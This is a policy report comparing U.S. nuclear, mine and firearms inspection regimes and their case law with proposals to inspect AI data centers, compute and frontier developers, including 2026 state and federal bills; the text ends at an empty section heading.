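# Nuclear, Mining and Firearms Inspections as Models for Inspecting AI Data Centers and Frontier Models

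## The three inspectorates and the AI facilities to be inspected

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) and the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) are U.S. federal agencies whose staff routinely enter private premises to check whether a business follows the rules for its industry. They can do this without suspecting a crime and, under conditions the courts have set case by case, without a warrant. In these inspections, an official examines the premises, records, equipment or staff and writes down any problems.

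AI has some rules but very little inspection. The European Union puts extra duties on developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, but the developers supply that number themselves. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed the European, American and British arrangements and found that none had an independent technical means of checking such figures. International proposals tend to be modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which verifies treaties between states. The three American agencies do more ordinary work, which a single government could set up under its own law. What would a government be copying if it inspected AI companies as the United States inspects reactors, mines and gun shops?

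### The agencies

The NRC licenses and inspects civilian nuclear facilities. The largest are the power plants, which had 94 reactors at 54 sites in March 2026, according to the Energy Information Administration's page *U.S. nuclear industry*. The NRC also licenses nine plants in the nuclear fuel cycle and oversees more than 2,000 licenses for radioactive material in medicine, research and industry. It exists to prevent releases of radiation, which are rare but could reach people far from the facility. Its powers over reactors come from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, but Congress created the NRC only in 1974, when it separated the regulation of nuclear power from its promotion.

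MSHA, part of the Department of Labor, inspects every mine in the country, from deep coal mines to gravel pits. MSHA's *Mine Safety and Health At A Glance* (2026) lists 12,568 mines for fiscal 2025, only 886 of them coal mines, with about 327,000 miners. In mining, the people at risk are the workers. In 1978, the agency's first year under the Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977 (the Mine Act), 242 miners died in accidents; in fiscal 2025, 28 did. Inspection does not account for all of that decline, because coal mining has shrunk. Between 2019 and 2025 alone, the number of coal miners fell by about a quarter. Mines do not need a license from MSHA, so the agency cannot punish an operator by revoking one. Its strongest tool is the withdrawal order, which requires people to leave all or part of a mine until the operator corrects a hazard.

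ATF is mainly a law enforcement agency, but it also employs 722 industry operations investigators, who inspect licensed businesses. ATF's *Facts and Figures for Fiscal Year 2025* lists 127,739 firearms licensees. This overstates the size of the trade because almost 50,000 of them are collectors; dealers and pawnbrokers together number about 52,000. Another 8,955 licenses and permits cover explosives. The firearms licenses are based on the Gun Control Act of 1968, and the explosives licenses and permits on a federal explosives law of 1970. Although the harm seldom happens at the shop, ATF inspects it to keep guons from passing from lawful commerce into the illegal market and to ensure that police can trace guns recovered at crime scenes. Police and other agencies requested 654,879 traces in fiscal 2025.

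### One ordinary inspection of each kind

The NRC stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant, NRC employees whose permanent workplace is that one plant. Under NRC's *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2026), the manual in force since July, a site with three reactors gets three. The NRC kept its resident inspectors when it cut other reactor inspection in March 2026. Reporters from an Illinois radio station followed two of them, Jeffrey Steward and Arsalan Muneeruddin, through an hour of security checks at the Clinton plant for WGLT's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission resident inspectors keep an eye on Clinton plant*. The inspectors' office there is officially a small patch of federal land within the plant.

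An illustrated NRC booklet from 2013 describes the inspector's morning routine. The inspector passes through the same checkpoints as the plant's staff and goes to the control room, where the operators explain what state the reactor is in. The inspector then attends the managers' meeting about the day's work, reports to the NRC's regional office, and decides what to inspect based on safety. According to the NRC, that can mean reading the operators' logbook, watching a test or repair of an important system, asking workers whether they have any concerns, or checking that the plant has fixed the problems recorded in its own files. The two resident inspectors at Clinton try to visit every room within a couple of weeks, and they also visit during the night shift. The NRC expects at least 50 hours of inspection a year at each site on weekends, on holidays or between about six in the evening and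 six in the morning, and tells inspectors to avoid a predictable schedule.

On some days, an event determines what the inspectors examine. One January, the Clinton reactor shut down automatically, and at first the inspectors knew only that it had stopped. They asked questions until details emerged. The cause was an electrical fault 17 miles away, on equipment that the plant's owner did not run.

The residents document their results in quarterly NRC reports, which the public can read. Inspectors hand minor problems to the plant, which must track and correct them under its own program, and normally leave them out of the report. Visiting specialists write their own reports. NRC's *Palisades Nuclear Plant* (2026), a typical example, describes an inspection of the Michigan plant by three radiation specialists between February 23 and March 20. They discussed the results with the plant's managers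 on August 12 and recorded two findings of "very low safety significance". The agency sent its letter on August 31, more than five months after the inspection ended, and gave the company 30 days to contest the violations. That delay matters little at a reactor that has stood for decades, but an AI developer could have replaced the inspected model by then.

According to PolicyRisk, a policy reference site, the law requires four regular inspections a year for an underground coal mine and two for a surface mine. MSHA's *General Inspection Procedures Handbook* (2019), which the agency still lists as current, sets out the procedure. Before leaving the office, the inspector reads the mine's file, which includes its past violations, accidents, and plans for ventilation and roof support. The inspector gives the mine no advance notice.

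On arrival the inspector tells the operator and the miners' representatives what kind of inspection this is, so that each side can send someone along. After a short look at the map and the latest safety records, the group goes underground, starting where miners are cutting coal. The inspector varies the route from one visit to the next. At the coal face the inspector watches a complete mining cycle, measures how much air is moving and in which direction, and tests the methane monitors on the machines with a known mixture of methane and air. A monitor passes if it reads within 10 percent of the true value. The inspector then checks the rest of the mine, including at least one tunnel of every intake and return airway from end to end, the whole length of the conveyor belts, the air behind the walls that close off old workings, and about a quarter of the emergency breathing devices that miners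 wear or keep near them. The inspector dates and initials each stretch on a map until the marks cover the mine.

Mine operators have to examine their own mines too, before and during shifts and every week, and record the hazards they find. The inspector compares those records with the conditions underground. If a record says a tunnel is clear but the inspector finds it deep in coal dust, that is evidence that the operator failed both to control the dust and to report it. For each violation, the inspector writes a citation that describes it, names the rule and sets a deadline for the repair. The citation also notes how badly the violation could hurt someone and how long the operator could have known about it. The inspector discusses the results with both sides during the inspection and files a summary report at the end. In fiscal 2025, MSHA spent an average of 224 hours inspecting each coal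 mine and 21 hours inspecting each mine of any other kind. Where a mine stores explosives, the inspector also checks them against ATF's rules and, within ten days, sends ATF a form listing any violations.

Inspecting a gun dealer involves much more counting. The Gun Control Act allows one routine inspection in twelve months, though an inspection may last several days, as the trade magazine Small Arms Review explains. ATF's *Firearms Compliance Inspections*, written for dealers, describes the visit. An investigator arrives during business hours, generally unannounced, shows credentials and explains the purpose. The investigator asks who owns and runs the business and how it secures its stock, then counts every firearm on the premises. The count must match the acquisition and disposition record, or "bound book", where the dealer enters every gun that arrives or leaves. The investigator also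 reads the Forms 4473, which record each buyer's identity and background check.

At the end of the inspection, the investigator and the dealer review a report of any violations. The investigator writes down the dealer's response, including any corrections already under way, and the dealer later receives a signed copy. Of the 8,472 firearms inspections in fiscal 2025, 4,604 found no violations. The ten most common violations in the others all concerned records, forms or reports. A dealer who refuses entry can lose the license, but revocations have become rare. *ATF Leaders Pander to Gun Rights Groups at 2026 Conference* (Lickenbrock, 2026), an article for the gun-control group Everytown, quotes the agency's director as counting only 12 by late September 2026.

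The agencies differ in how much they inspect. The NRC examines small samples, which its inspectors choose for their importance to safety rather than at random. It reasons that if a plant handles its most significant items properly, its processes probably work. MSHA inspects the entire mine. ATF counts the entire stock of firearms and spends far less effort on how anyone uses them afterwards. A government applying these models to AI would need more than one of these methods, because an inspector can count every chip in a building but cannot test every request a user might make to a model.

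### What there is to inspect in AI

The most visible part of AI is the data center, a building that houses many computers and the power supply and cooling they need. The data centers relevant to this report contain AI chips, which are processors specialized for training or running AI models, such as Nvidia's H100. Compute is the processing capacity that these chips provide. Ansari explains that regulators have settled on compute because big installations use so much electricity that they are hard to hide, governments can restrict who buys advanced chips, and arithmetic operations can be counted. Checking the chips would be familiar work for an ATF investigator, who already checks racks of firearms against a list of serial numbers.

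Inspectors can't tell from a chip's serial number what the chip is being used for, so the next thing to inspect is the job. A training run is the long computation that produces a model, in which the chips process very large amounts of data and adjust the model slightly at each step. Its size in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, is the number of chips times the operations each actually performs per second times the length of the run in seconds. An H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second in a number format common in training. If a run achieved 40 percent of that, 10,000 chips would reach the European threshold of 10²⁵ in about 29 days. After training, other jobs run the finished model for its users, often on the same kind of chip.

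Cloud companies, which rent out computing over the internet, already record which chips a customer uses, for how many hours, and with how much power and network traffic, for billing and fraud detection. Researchers have built software that identifies AI training from such signals with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs, but under cooperative conditions. Nobody has systematically tested it against a customer who disguises the job. Electricity use alone is a cruder signal. BLOOM, a language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day in training, but a climate simulation can draw power in much the same way, and Ansari found no published estimate of how often a power-based check would raise a false alarm.

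A training run produces a very long list of numbers, the model's weights, which determine how the model responds to any input. The weights are a file, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model, whether or not the developer knows about it. The comparison with guns begins to weaken here, because a stolen rifle is missing from the rack, while a thief who copies the weights leaves the original in place.

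Inspections would also cover the company's internal safeguards, including its tests for dangerous abilities, the filters that block harmful requests, its limits on which employees can access the weights, and its procedures for when something goes wrong. An inspector might not see any of these during a week-long visit to a data center. Examining them requires documents, access to internal systems and conversations with staff, which is closer to a resident inspector's daily work than to a stock count. Some proposals would place evaluators inside AI companies to do this.

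A nuclear power plant has one licensee responsible for the building, the reactor, the logbooks and the safety program. In AI, those responsibilities may be split among three parties. The data center's operator runs the building and often owns the chips. The cloud customer rents time on them. The frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable models, produces the weights and designs the safeguards. One company can fill all three roles, as Google does when it trains its own models in its own data centers. But suppose a bank runs a developer's model on chips it rents from a cloud company. The cloud company can show an inspector the chips, the power readings and the bill. The bank knows what the job was for. Only the developer can explain how it tested the model, and its staff may never have entered the building. An inspector with authority over only the operator could inventory the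 hardware but would learn little about the job's purpose or the model's testing.

The division of roles also makes evasion easier. A cloud company's records cover only its own customers, so a developer could spread a training run across several providers and stay below the reporting line at each, or buy its own chips and appear in no provider's records. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required reports from both developers above a training threshold and cloud companies with clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, roughly 100,000 H100s at full speed. The government revoked the order in January 2025, before anyone had tested how complete the reports would be if a company wanted to mislead.

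Of the three agencies, MSHA has the most relevant experience with shared sites. Mine operators hire contractors for much of their work, and regular inspections also cover the contractors and their work areas. This coverage matters because seven of the 28 people who died at mines in fiscal 2025 worked for contractors. An AI inspectorate that followed this practice would inspect each data center as a single site and hold each company there responsible for its own part, though it would still have to visit the developer elsewhere.

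The table sets out the routine form of each regime, with ATF's column confined to firearms dealers.

| | NRC: reactors | MSHA: mines | ATF: firearms dealers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Frequency** | Daily presence of residents | Four a year underground, two at the surface | At most one routine inspection in 12 months |
| **Notice** | None for residents' rounds | None | Generally none |
| **Records** | Operator logs and corrective-action files | Safety-examination books and training records | Bound book and Forms 4473 |
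| **Equipment** | Risk-based samples of safety systems | Airflow readings and methane-monitor tests | Full count of firearms |
| **Sanction** | Extra inspections, fines or a shutdown order | Fines or a withdrawal order | Warning or loss of license |

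## Legal authority to enter without a warrant

An official who wants to inspect a business in the United States normally needs the owner's consent or a warrant. The Fourth Amendment to the Constitution bars unreasonable searches, and in 1967 the Supreme Court applied it to routine business inspections in *See v. City of Seattle*. A fire inspector canvassing the city had asked to look inside Norman See's locked warehouse. See refused because the inspector had no warrant, and a court convicted him. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction.

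The Court meant an administrative warrant, which is much easier to get than the kind police need. Police must show a judge why they expect to find evidence of a crime. The Court explained the same day in *Camara v. Municipal Court* that an agency has to show only that it picked the building under a reasonable plan, such as visiting every warehouse in a district every few years.

When Congress created the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) to regulate safety in ordinary workplaces, it tried to let inspectors enter without warrants. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), an OSHA inspector arrived at an electrical and plumbing business in Pocatello, Idaho. No one had complained about the business; it had come up in the agency's selection process. The owner, Bill Barlow, refused to let the inspector in, and the Supreme Court sided with him, 5–3, because the law covered almost every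 business in the country and let OSHA's staff decide whom to search and when. The government objected that requiring warrants would undermine surprise inspections. The Court replied that most owners consent anyway, and that an inspector can get a warrant beforehand without telling the owner.

### How guns, mines and junkyards became exceptions

The exception to the warrant requirement began with *Colonnade Catering v. United States* (1970), in which the Supreme Court accepted that Congress could authorize inspections of liquor dealers without a warrant because governments had supervised the trade for centuries. The government still lost the case, because its agents had broken the lock on a storeroom and Congress had provided only a fine for refusing entry.

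*United States v. Biswell* (1972) extended the warrant exception to guns. A Treasury agent inspected a licensed pawnbroker's books and asked to see his locked gun storeroom. When the pawnbroker asked about a warrant, the agent said he had none but gave him a copy of the Gun Control Act's inspection clause. The pawnbroker replied, "Well, that's what it says, so I guess it's okay," and the agent found two sawed-off rifles inside. The Court upheld the search, reasoning that only frequent, unannounced inspections would deter dealers from hiding illegal sales, and that anyone who accepts a federal license in a "pervasively regulated business" knows to expect inspections. The justices admitted that federal gun control had a shorter history than liquor control.

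In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), a federal inspector returned to a Wisconsin stone quarry to see whether it had corrected 25 earlier violations. The company's president, Douglas Dewey, stopped the inspection partway through and demanded a warrant. Quarries have no license, so the Court couldn't say that Dewey had agreed to inspection by accepting one. It relied instead on the Mine Act, in which Congress had named the sites to be inspected, set the number of visits a year, and tied inspections to published safety standards. If an operator refused entry, the inspector could not force a way in. The government had to ask a federal judge for an order, which gave the operator a chance to object. The Court concluded that the program's "certainty and regularity" made it an adequate substitute for a warrant.

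*New York v. Burger* (1987) turned this reasoning into a test. Five plainclothes police officers walked into Joseph Burger's junkyard in Brooklyn and asked for the license and the record of vehicles that state law required. Burger had neither. The officers copied identification numbers from cars and parts, and several turned out to belong to stolen vehicles. The Court upheld the search, 6–3. Once a court decides that an industry is closely regulated, a warrantless inspection is reasonable if:

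- the government has a substantial interest behind the regulation;
- inspecting without a warrant is necessary to make the regulation work;
- the statute tells owners to expect inspections and limits the inspectors' discretion over time, place and scope, so that it substitutes for a warrant.

In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), a group of motel owners challenged an ordinance that let police read a hotel's guest register on demand and arrest a clerk on the spot for refusing. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 against the city, which had argued that hotels were a closely regulated industry. The majority wrote that in 45 years the Court had recognized only four such industries (liquor, guns, mines and automobile junkyards), and that nothing about running a hotel posed a comparable "clear and significant risk to the public welfare". The Court has not added an industry to that list since. The owner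 of any other business must have a chance to contest a demand before a neutral decision-maker, such as a judge, before facing a penalty.

| Case | Sites covered | Stated frequency | What officials could examine | If the owner refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Biswell (upheld)** | Licensed gun dealers | None at that time | Records, firearms and ammunition | License at risk |
| **Dewey (upheld)** | Every mine | Four or two visits a year | Compliance with safety standards | Government asks a judge for an order |
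| **Burger (upheld)** | Vehicle dismantlers | None | Records, vehicles and parts | Criminal charge |
| **Patel (struck down)** | Every hotel in the city | None | Guest register | Criminal charge |

No single design feature in the table decides the outcome. New York's junkyard law had no inspection schedule and no court order, but the Court upheld it because it had already classed junkyards as closely regulated. For industries outside that group, the court order is essential. The Mine Act has every protection the justices have praised, which makes it the safest model for an industry whose status is uncertain.

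### Nuclear licenses as consent

The Supreme Court has never ruled on an NRC inspection, and the agency has had little need for a ruling. The Atomic Energy Act requires a license to run a reactor, and NRC rules require each licensee to let the agency inspect its records, premises and activities, and to give resident inspectors an office on site. A company that turned an inspector away would violate the terms of its license, which few owners of a multibillion-dollar plant would risk.

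A license doesn't make every search reasonable. In *See*, the Court declined to condemn licensing inspections but said it would judge such programs case by case. A condition that exposed a licensee's entire private life would have little to do with reactor safety. Still, licensing has a large practical advantage because the applicant agrees in advance, in writing, to a definite list of access rights, which avoids arguments at the gate about what the company expected. AI developers in the United States hold no such license.

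### Three possible AI inspection laws

Suppose Congress let officials visit any company that had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the July text of the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The officials could visit four times a year, during business hours, to read safety test results, check who can access the model's weights and question the responsible staff. If the company refused, the officials would need a court order.

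The government's interest would easily meet that part of *Burger*'s test. New York met it by citing car theft, and the bill sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The limits on time and scope would also satisfy the test if Congress listed the records that inspectors could examine. A clause opening "all systems" to inspection would expose source code, business plans and private messages to any inspector.

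It is harder to show that warrantless inspections are necessary. A developer can delete a log in seconds, which is a good reason for surprise inspections, but *Barlow's* showed that officials can get a warrant without alerting the company. The law would cover only a handful of companies, so one judge could handle four warrants a year for each. The argument for warrantless entry is much stronger for officials who work inside the company every day, because asking a judge for permission each morning would serve no purpose.

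A law that covered data centers instead could reach too many businesses. The law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) explains that Senator Mark Warner of Virginia has proposed disclosure rules for every facility with a power demand of at least 25 megawatts, whether or not it runs AI. If Congress used the same definition for warrantless inspections, officials could enter buildings that host email and video, which would repeat OSHA's mistake in *Barlow's*. Counting chips and reading meters reveals less than reading a company's files, which supports warrantless entry. But the danger comes from what customers do with the chips, and an operator could hardly remove 10,000 processors while an inspector waited for a warrant.

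A narrower law could cover only buildings with more than a set number of AI chips. Even then, getting warrants would be safer and would place little burden on the agency. A schedule of visiting every such building twice a year is the sort of neutral plan required under *Camara*.

A law letting inspectors open a cloud customer's files without a warrant would probably fail in court. A hospital that rents AI chips hasn't entered a dangerous trade, and its files may contain patients' records and other material unrelated to AI. Since 1986, federal law has also restricted when a cloud company may give officials its customers' files, and agencies now generally get a warrant for the contents.

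The cloud company's own records of rented chips and hours are easier to obtain. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Court held that a bank's customer could not object when officials obtained the bank's records. The Court narrowed that rule for phone-location data in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). But the cloud company can object for itself, as the hotels did in *Patel*. In 2019 a federal judge in New York blocked an ordinance that would have made Airbnb and a competitor hand over data on their hosts every month. A subpoena that the cloud company can challenge before any fine begins would avoid most of these legal problems.

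### Whether a new industry can qualify

All of this assumes that frontier AI development is a closely regulated industry, which a court would have to decide before applying *Burger*'s test. The best support for the idea that it could be one comes from *Dewey*, in which a quarry's owners argued that stone quarries lacked a long history of inspection. The Court said that history mattered but could not be the only criterion, because new industries with enormous potential hazards could then never face warrantless inspection, however carefully Congress designed it. The Court gave nuclear power as an example. *Biswell* also helps, since the Gun Control Act was only four years old when the Court decided the case. *Patel* distinguished hotels from the four recognized industries partly on the basis of danger, which Congress could document for frontier models.

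Lower courts have been less strict than the *Patel* majority. Justice Antonin Scalia pointed out in his dissent that they had already extended the exception to pharmacies, nursing homes, barbershops and rabbit dealers.

The opposing argument starts with *Patel*, the Court's most recent decision on the exception. The majority called the exception narrow and treated history as relevant. It refused to count general rules on licensing, taxes and sanitation, because almost any business would then qualify. The same objection applies to today's AI laws, which mainly require companies to publish documents and report incidents. Publishing a safety plan doesn't give a developer reason to expect inspections of its offices. Even extensive regulation may not suffice. In *Zadeh v. Robinson* (2019), a federal appeals court held that medicine as a whole was not closely regulated, despite its licenses and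 boards, because doctors had no history of warrantless inspections.

Congress also cannot make an industry closely regulated just by authorizing warrantless inspections of it. That reasoning would be circular, and under it OSHA would have won in *Barlow's*.

*Dewey* is more useful against the objection about novelty than the one about circularity. AI's short history shouldn't rule out warrantless inspection, but a court would want to see substantial safety rules for a small, defined group of companies, with inspection as a way to enforce them. Congress hasn't enacted such rules. Even if it does, it would be reckless to make the inspection program depend on winning this argument. If inspectors could get a court order when a company refused entry, most inspections could proceed even if judges decided that AI was an ordinary business.

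### Rights of access in late 2026

For now, the federal government mostly relies on AI developers to agree to testing. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing office in the Commerce Department, has had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI since 2024, originally under another name. In June 2026, Executive Order 14409 set up a wider program in which developers may submit models for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before release. The constitutional basis for this testing is the company's consent, which it can withdraw.

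A developer might be unwise to refuse inspectors entry. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) describes how on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. Bullock calls this a de facto licensing regime built on powers not designed for AI. The regime put great pressure on developers to cooperate, but it gave no official the right to enter an office or read a log.

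According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31.

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi 2026), describes this approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while government bodies check their claims. The law relies much more on trust than on checking. It gives state officials no right to visit a developer, and Bullock notes that xAI can comply with a minimal framework written in general terms.

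Illinois goes further with SB 315, which requires developers to hire an independent auditor. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence" and follow generally accepted standards, but the state has no explicit power to write rules defining those standards. Because the developer chooses and pays the auditor, Bullock expects auditors to compete for business by being less demanding. The audit would be a private examination under contract, whereas an MSHA inspector has a legal right to enter a mine and is not chosen by its owner.

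Massachusetts might require independent testing of the most capable models. Its Senate passed such a provision in July, but the House version of the bill has no similar provision. According to *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026), the bill fails if the two chambers don't agree by January 5.

The European Commission has the strongest binding powers. Under the EU AI Act, it can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model. If the documents aren't enough to tell whether the developer is complying, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access to the model through its programming interface or other technical means, and to its source code. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a developer that refuses up to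 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These provisions let the Commission access a model remotely, but they don't let it search offices, as it can in competition cases. However, the EU AI Act as passed in 2024 gave the Commission's AI Office the powers of a product-safety authority over an AI system whose developer also made the underlying model. Under EU product law, those powers include unannounced visits. They don't extend to a company that supplies only the model.

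### What Congress is considering

Warner's package, announced in July 2026, would require developers to take part in federal testing that is now voluntary. King & Spalding explains that his Secure AI Act would require a developer to give the National Security Agency access to a covered model at least 21 days before release. The developer would have to supply the weights, configuration files and software needed to run the model, so the agency could test it without entering the company's premises. A developer that failed to provide access would face fines of at least $100,000 for each day the model remained available, but only after a notice and seven days to comply. Those seven days would give the developer time to go to court, though they don't amount to a hearing. The bill would not make release depend on the test results or on the agency finishing its tests.

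The companion bill on data centers does not provide for inspections. It would require operators to report their electricity use, water use and backup power to two federal agencies, which would publish the figures. It would also void confidentiality clauses that prevent this disclosure. That provision is worth copying in any AI inspection law, because cloud companies, landlords and customers could otherwise cite their contracts with one another to keep an inspector out.

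The FRONTIER Act would rely on private examiners. Under its July text, a developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending, both over three years, would have to hire an outside auditor every year. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also need a federally licensed "independent verification organization", which would monitor it continuously and report at least every six months.

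Both kinds of examiner would have access to the records, staff and systems "reasonably necessary" for their work. But the developer could forbid the annual auditor to take notes or copies, and could require that all reading be done on its premises. For the licensed organization, the developer's restrictions would have to be "narrowly tailored", and the organization would have to describe any serious limit on its access in its report. This reporting rule is useful because the government would at least learn when an inspector couldn't see something.

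The Fourth Amendment would still apply if the bill used private examiners. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court treated drug and alcohol tests by private railroads as government searches because federal rules required or encouraged them, although it upheld the tests. The July text lets the Attorney General seek a court injunction against a developer that denies access to its annual auditor, much as the government can against a mine. But according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), fines under the audit and verification rules could reach $1 million per violation per day. The access clauses provide no way to contest a request before fines begin to accumulate, the same defect that invalidated the Los Angeles ordinance, though adding a sentence or two could fix this.

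Trahan has since revised the bill. The July version would have blocked new state rules on auditing, transparency and incident reporting for catastrophic risks. The revised version no longer overrides stronger state laws, Hashim and colleagues report, and it still sets no binding federal safety standards. The lack of standards could matter in court, because *Dewey* depended on inspectors checking mines against specific published standards. An examiner who judges whether a company's safeguards are "adequate" has much more discretion than one who tests whether a methane monitor reads within 10 percent.

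Senator Adam Schiff of California introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026. Three months earlier, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), he had called independent monitors within AI companies one of the most promising suggestions. Hashim and colleagues write that the bill would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model, and that independent organizations would do the verification.

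The SAFE AI Act would instead put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before the companies use them internally or release them. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on November 19 and then a discussion draft. Maloy, the only Republican of the three, calls the evaluators "an outside set of eyes" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model, but Hashim and colleagues note that most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months.

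Each of the two newest bills adopts only part of the nuclear model. MONITOR has a license-like approval to which Congress could attach a right of entry, but it relies on private organizations to do the checking. SAFE has the equivalent of resident inspectors, but not the license that secures the NRC's access to a plant. A developer that objected to a permanent government presence could cite *Patel* to argue that it never agreed to one. Congress could address this by making access for SAFE's evaluators a condition of MONITOR's approval.

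## How often inspectors come

Congress set a minimum number of inspections for mines and explosives storage sites, and a maximum for gun dealers. It left the frequency of reactor inspections mostly to the NRC, which keeps inspectors at every plant all year.

### Why Congress chose minimums and a maximum

In November 1968, an explosion at a coal mine near Farmington, West Virginia, killed 78 miners. The next year, Congress required at least four full inspections a year of underground coal mines and two of surface coal mines. The Mine Act of 1977 extended those minimums to all other mines, after a fire in an Idaho silver mine had killed 91 people. Congress had lost patience with the Bureau of Mines, which had been responsible for both inspecting the industry and promoting it. Putting a number in the statute left inspectors less room to be lenient, and it was one reason the Supreme Court upheld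 mine inspections without a warrant in *Dewey*.

The Mine Act requires more frequent inspections of mines that release more methane. If a mine releases over a million cubic feet in 24 hours, an inspector must make a spot inspection of all or part of it at least once every five working days. The minimum is once every 10 working days for mines above 500,000 cubic feet and once every 15 for those above 200,000. These inspections must come at irregular intervals. The five-day rule also applies for five years after a gas explosion that kills or seriously injures someone.

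Federal law limits how often ATF can inspect gun dealers but sets no minimum, so a dealer can go twenty years without a visit. The Gun Control Act of 1968 let ATF inspect dealers at any reasonable time, and dealers complained to Congress that investigators kept coming back and built cases out of clerical mistakes. The Firearm Owners' Protection Act of 1986 therefore limited ATF to one routine inspection in any 12-month period. ATF can return sooner if it has a warrant, is tracing a gun in a criminal investigation, or is investigating someone other than the dealer.

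ATF's explosives inspections have a minimum frequency instead. After the September 11 attacks, Congress passed the Safe Explosives Act of 2002, which requires ATF to inspect a business's storage before issuing or renewing most licenses. Those licenses last three years, so ATF has to inspect about once every three years. Congress was worried that terrorists might rob places where explosives are stored, whereas it had seen gun dealers as needing protection from inspectors.

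The NRC began stationing two resident inspectors at every plant after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where part of a reactor's core melted. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026) explains that the agency had previously avoided questioning how owners ran their plants. Stationing residents is NRC policy, and it applies only to the current type of large reactor. The next generation may have no resident inspectors, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis in *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026).

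In 2005, Congress required one kind of nuclear inspection, the mock attack on a plant's guards, to take place at least every three years. *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (2026), by Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group critical of the nuclear industry, covers the program's earlier history. By 1998, the NRC had tested 57 plants, and at 27 of them the attackers got far enough to cause a simulated meltdown. Lyman writes that the industry lobbied against the program, and that the NRC shut it down that summer, then reinstated it after staff went to the press. After September 11, the tests went from one every eight years to one every three, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026).

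### How often they come in practice

MSHA told Congress that it had completed every required mine inspection in fiscal 2019 and 2020, and all but one in fiscal 2021. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *COVID-19* (2023), an audit of those claims, estimated that MSHA had not completed 1,589 inspections at 1,154 mines between fiscal 2018 and 2021.

Most of the shortfall came from trips to mines that were closed that day. Because visits are unannounced, inspectors sometimes find nobody at work, and MSHA counted 982 such trips in place of full inspections. MSHA's leaders argued that an attempted inspection could substitute for a real one, but the auditors replied that nobody had inspected the mine. The auditors also found hundreds of "complete" inspections for which the inspector had recorded no time at the mine, or less than an hour, although inspections of the same mines had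 usually taken at least eight hours. They added 598 of these to the shortfall, along with nine inspections that MSHA had simply missed.

MSHA also decides which mines need inspecting. The Mine Act makes no exception for idle mines, but the agency sorts mines into seven categories and requires no inspections of those it lists as new, temporarily idle or abandoned. Of 291 mines listed as temporarily idle, inspectors never visited 143 in the four years of the audit. Yet 79 of the 291 had reported hours of work to MSHA. Another 57 mines, listed as abandoned, reported more than 195,000 hours of work. Over the same period, 92 accidents or injuries, some fatal, occurred at mines in the categories MSHA exempted from inspection.

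Even so, the missing inspections amount to about 2 percent of the 78,598 the auditors analyzed. The true figure may be higher, because more than 9,000 mines had changed category and the auditors could not test them. But the statutory minimum got most working mines inspected, and it gave the auditors a standard for judging MSHA.

ATF has no such standard for guns. ATF's *Firearms Compliance Inspection Results* lists 9,696 inspections in fiscal 2024 and 8,472 in fiscal 2025, a drop of 13 percent. At the 2025 rate, ATF would need 15 years to visit each of its 127,739 firearms licensees once. If it skipped collectors and a few smaller groups and inspected only the 73,368 dealers, pawnbrokers and firearms manufacturers, it would visit each one every 8.7 years on average. The law would allow almost nine times as many visits. About 54 percent of inspections found no violations in both years, so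 ATF does not seem to have cut only the visits least likely to find any.

ATF inspects explosives businesses much more often than gun businesses. In fiscal 2025 it made 3,304 compliance inspections for 8,955 explosives licenses and permits, an average of one every 2.7 years for each, which is just within the three-year minimum. Having fewer of these businesses to inspect helps, but so does the law, because ATF can't put off inspecting an explosives business whose license is up for renewal, as it can with a gun business when investigators are scarce.

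### The NRC's cuts of 2026

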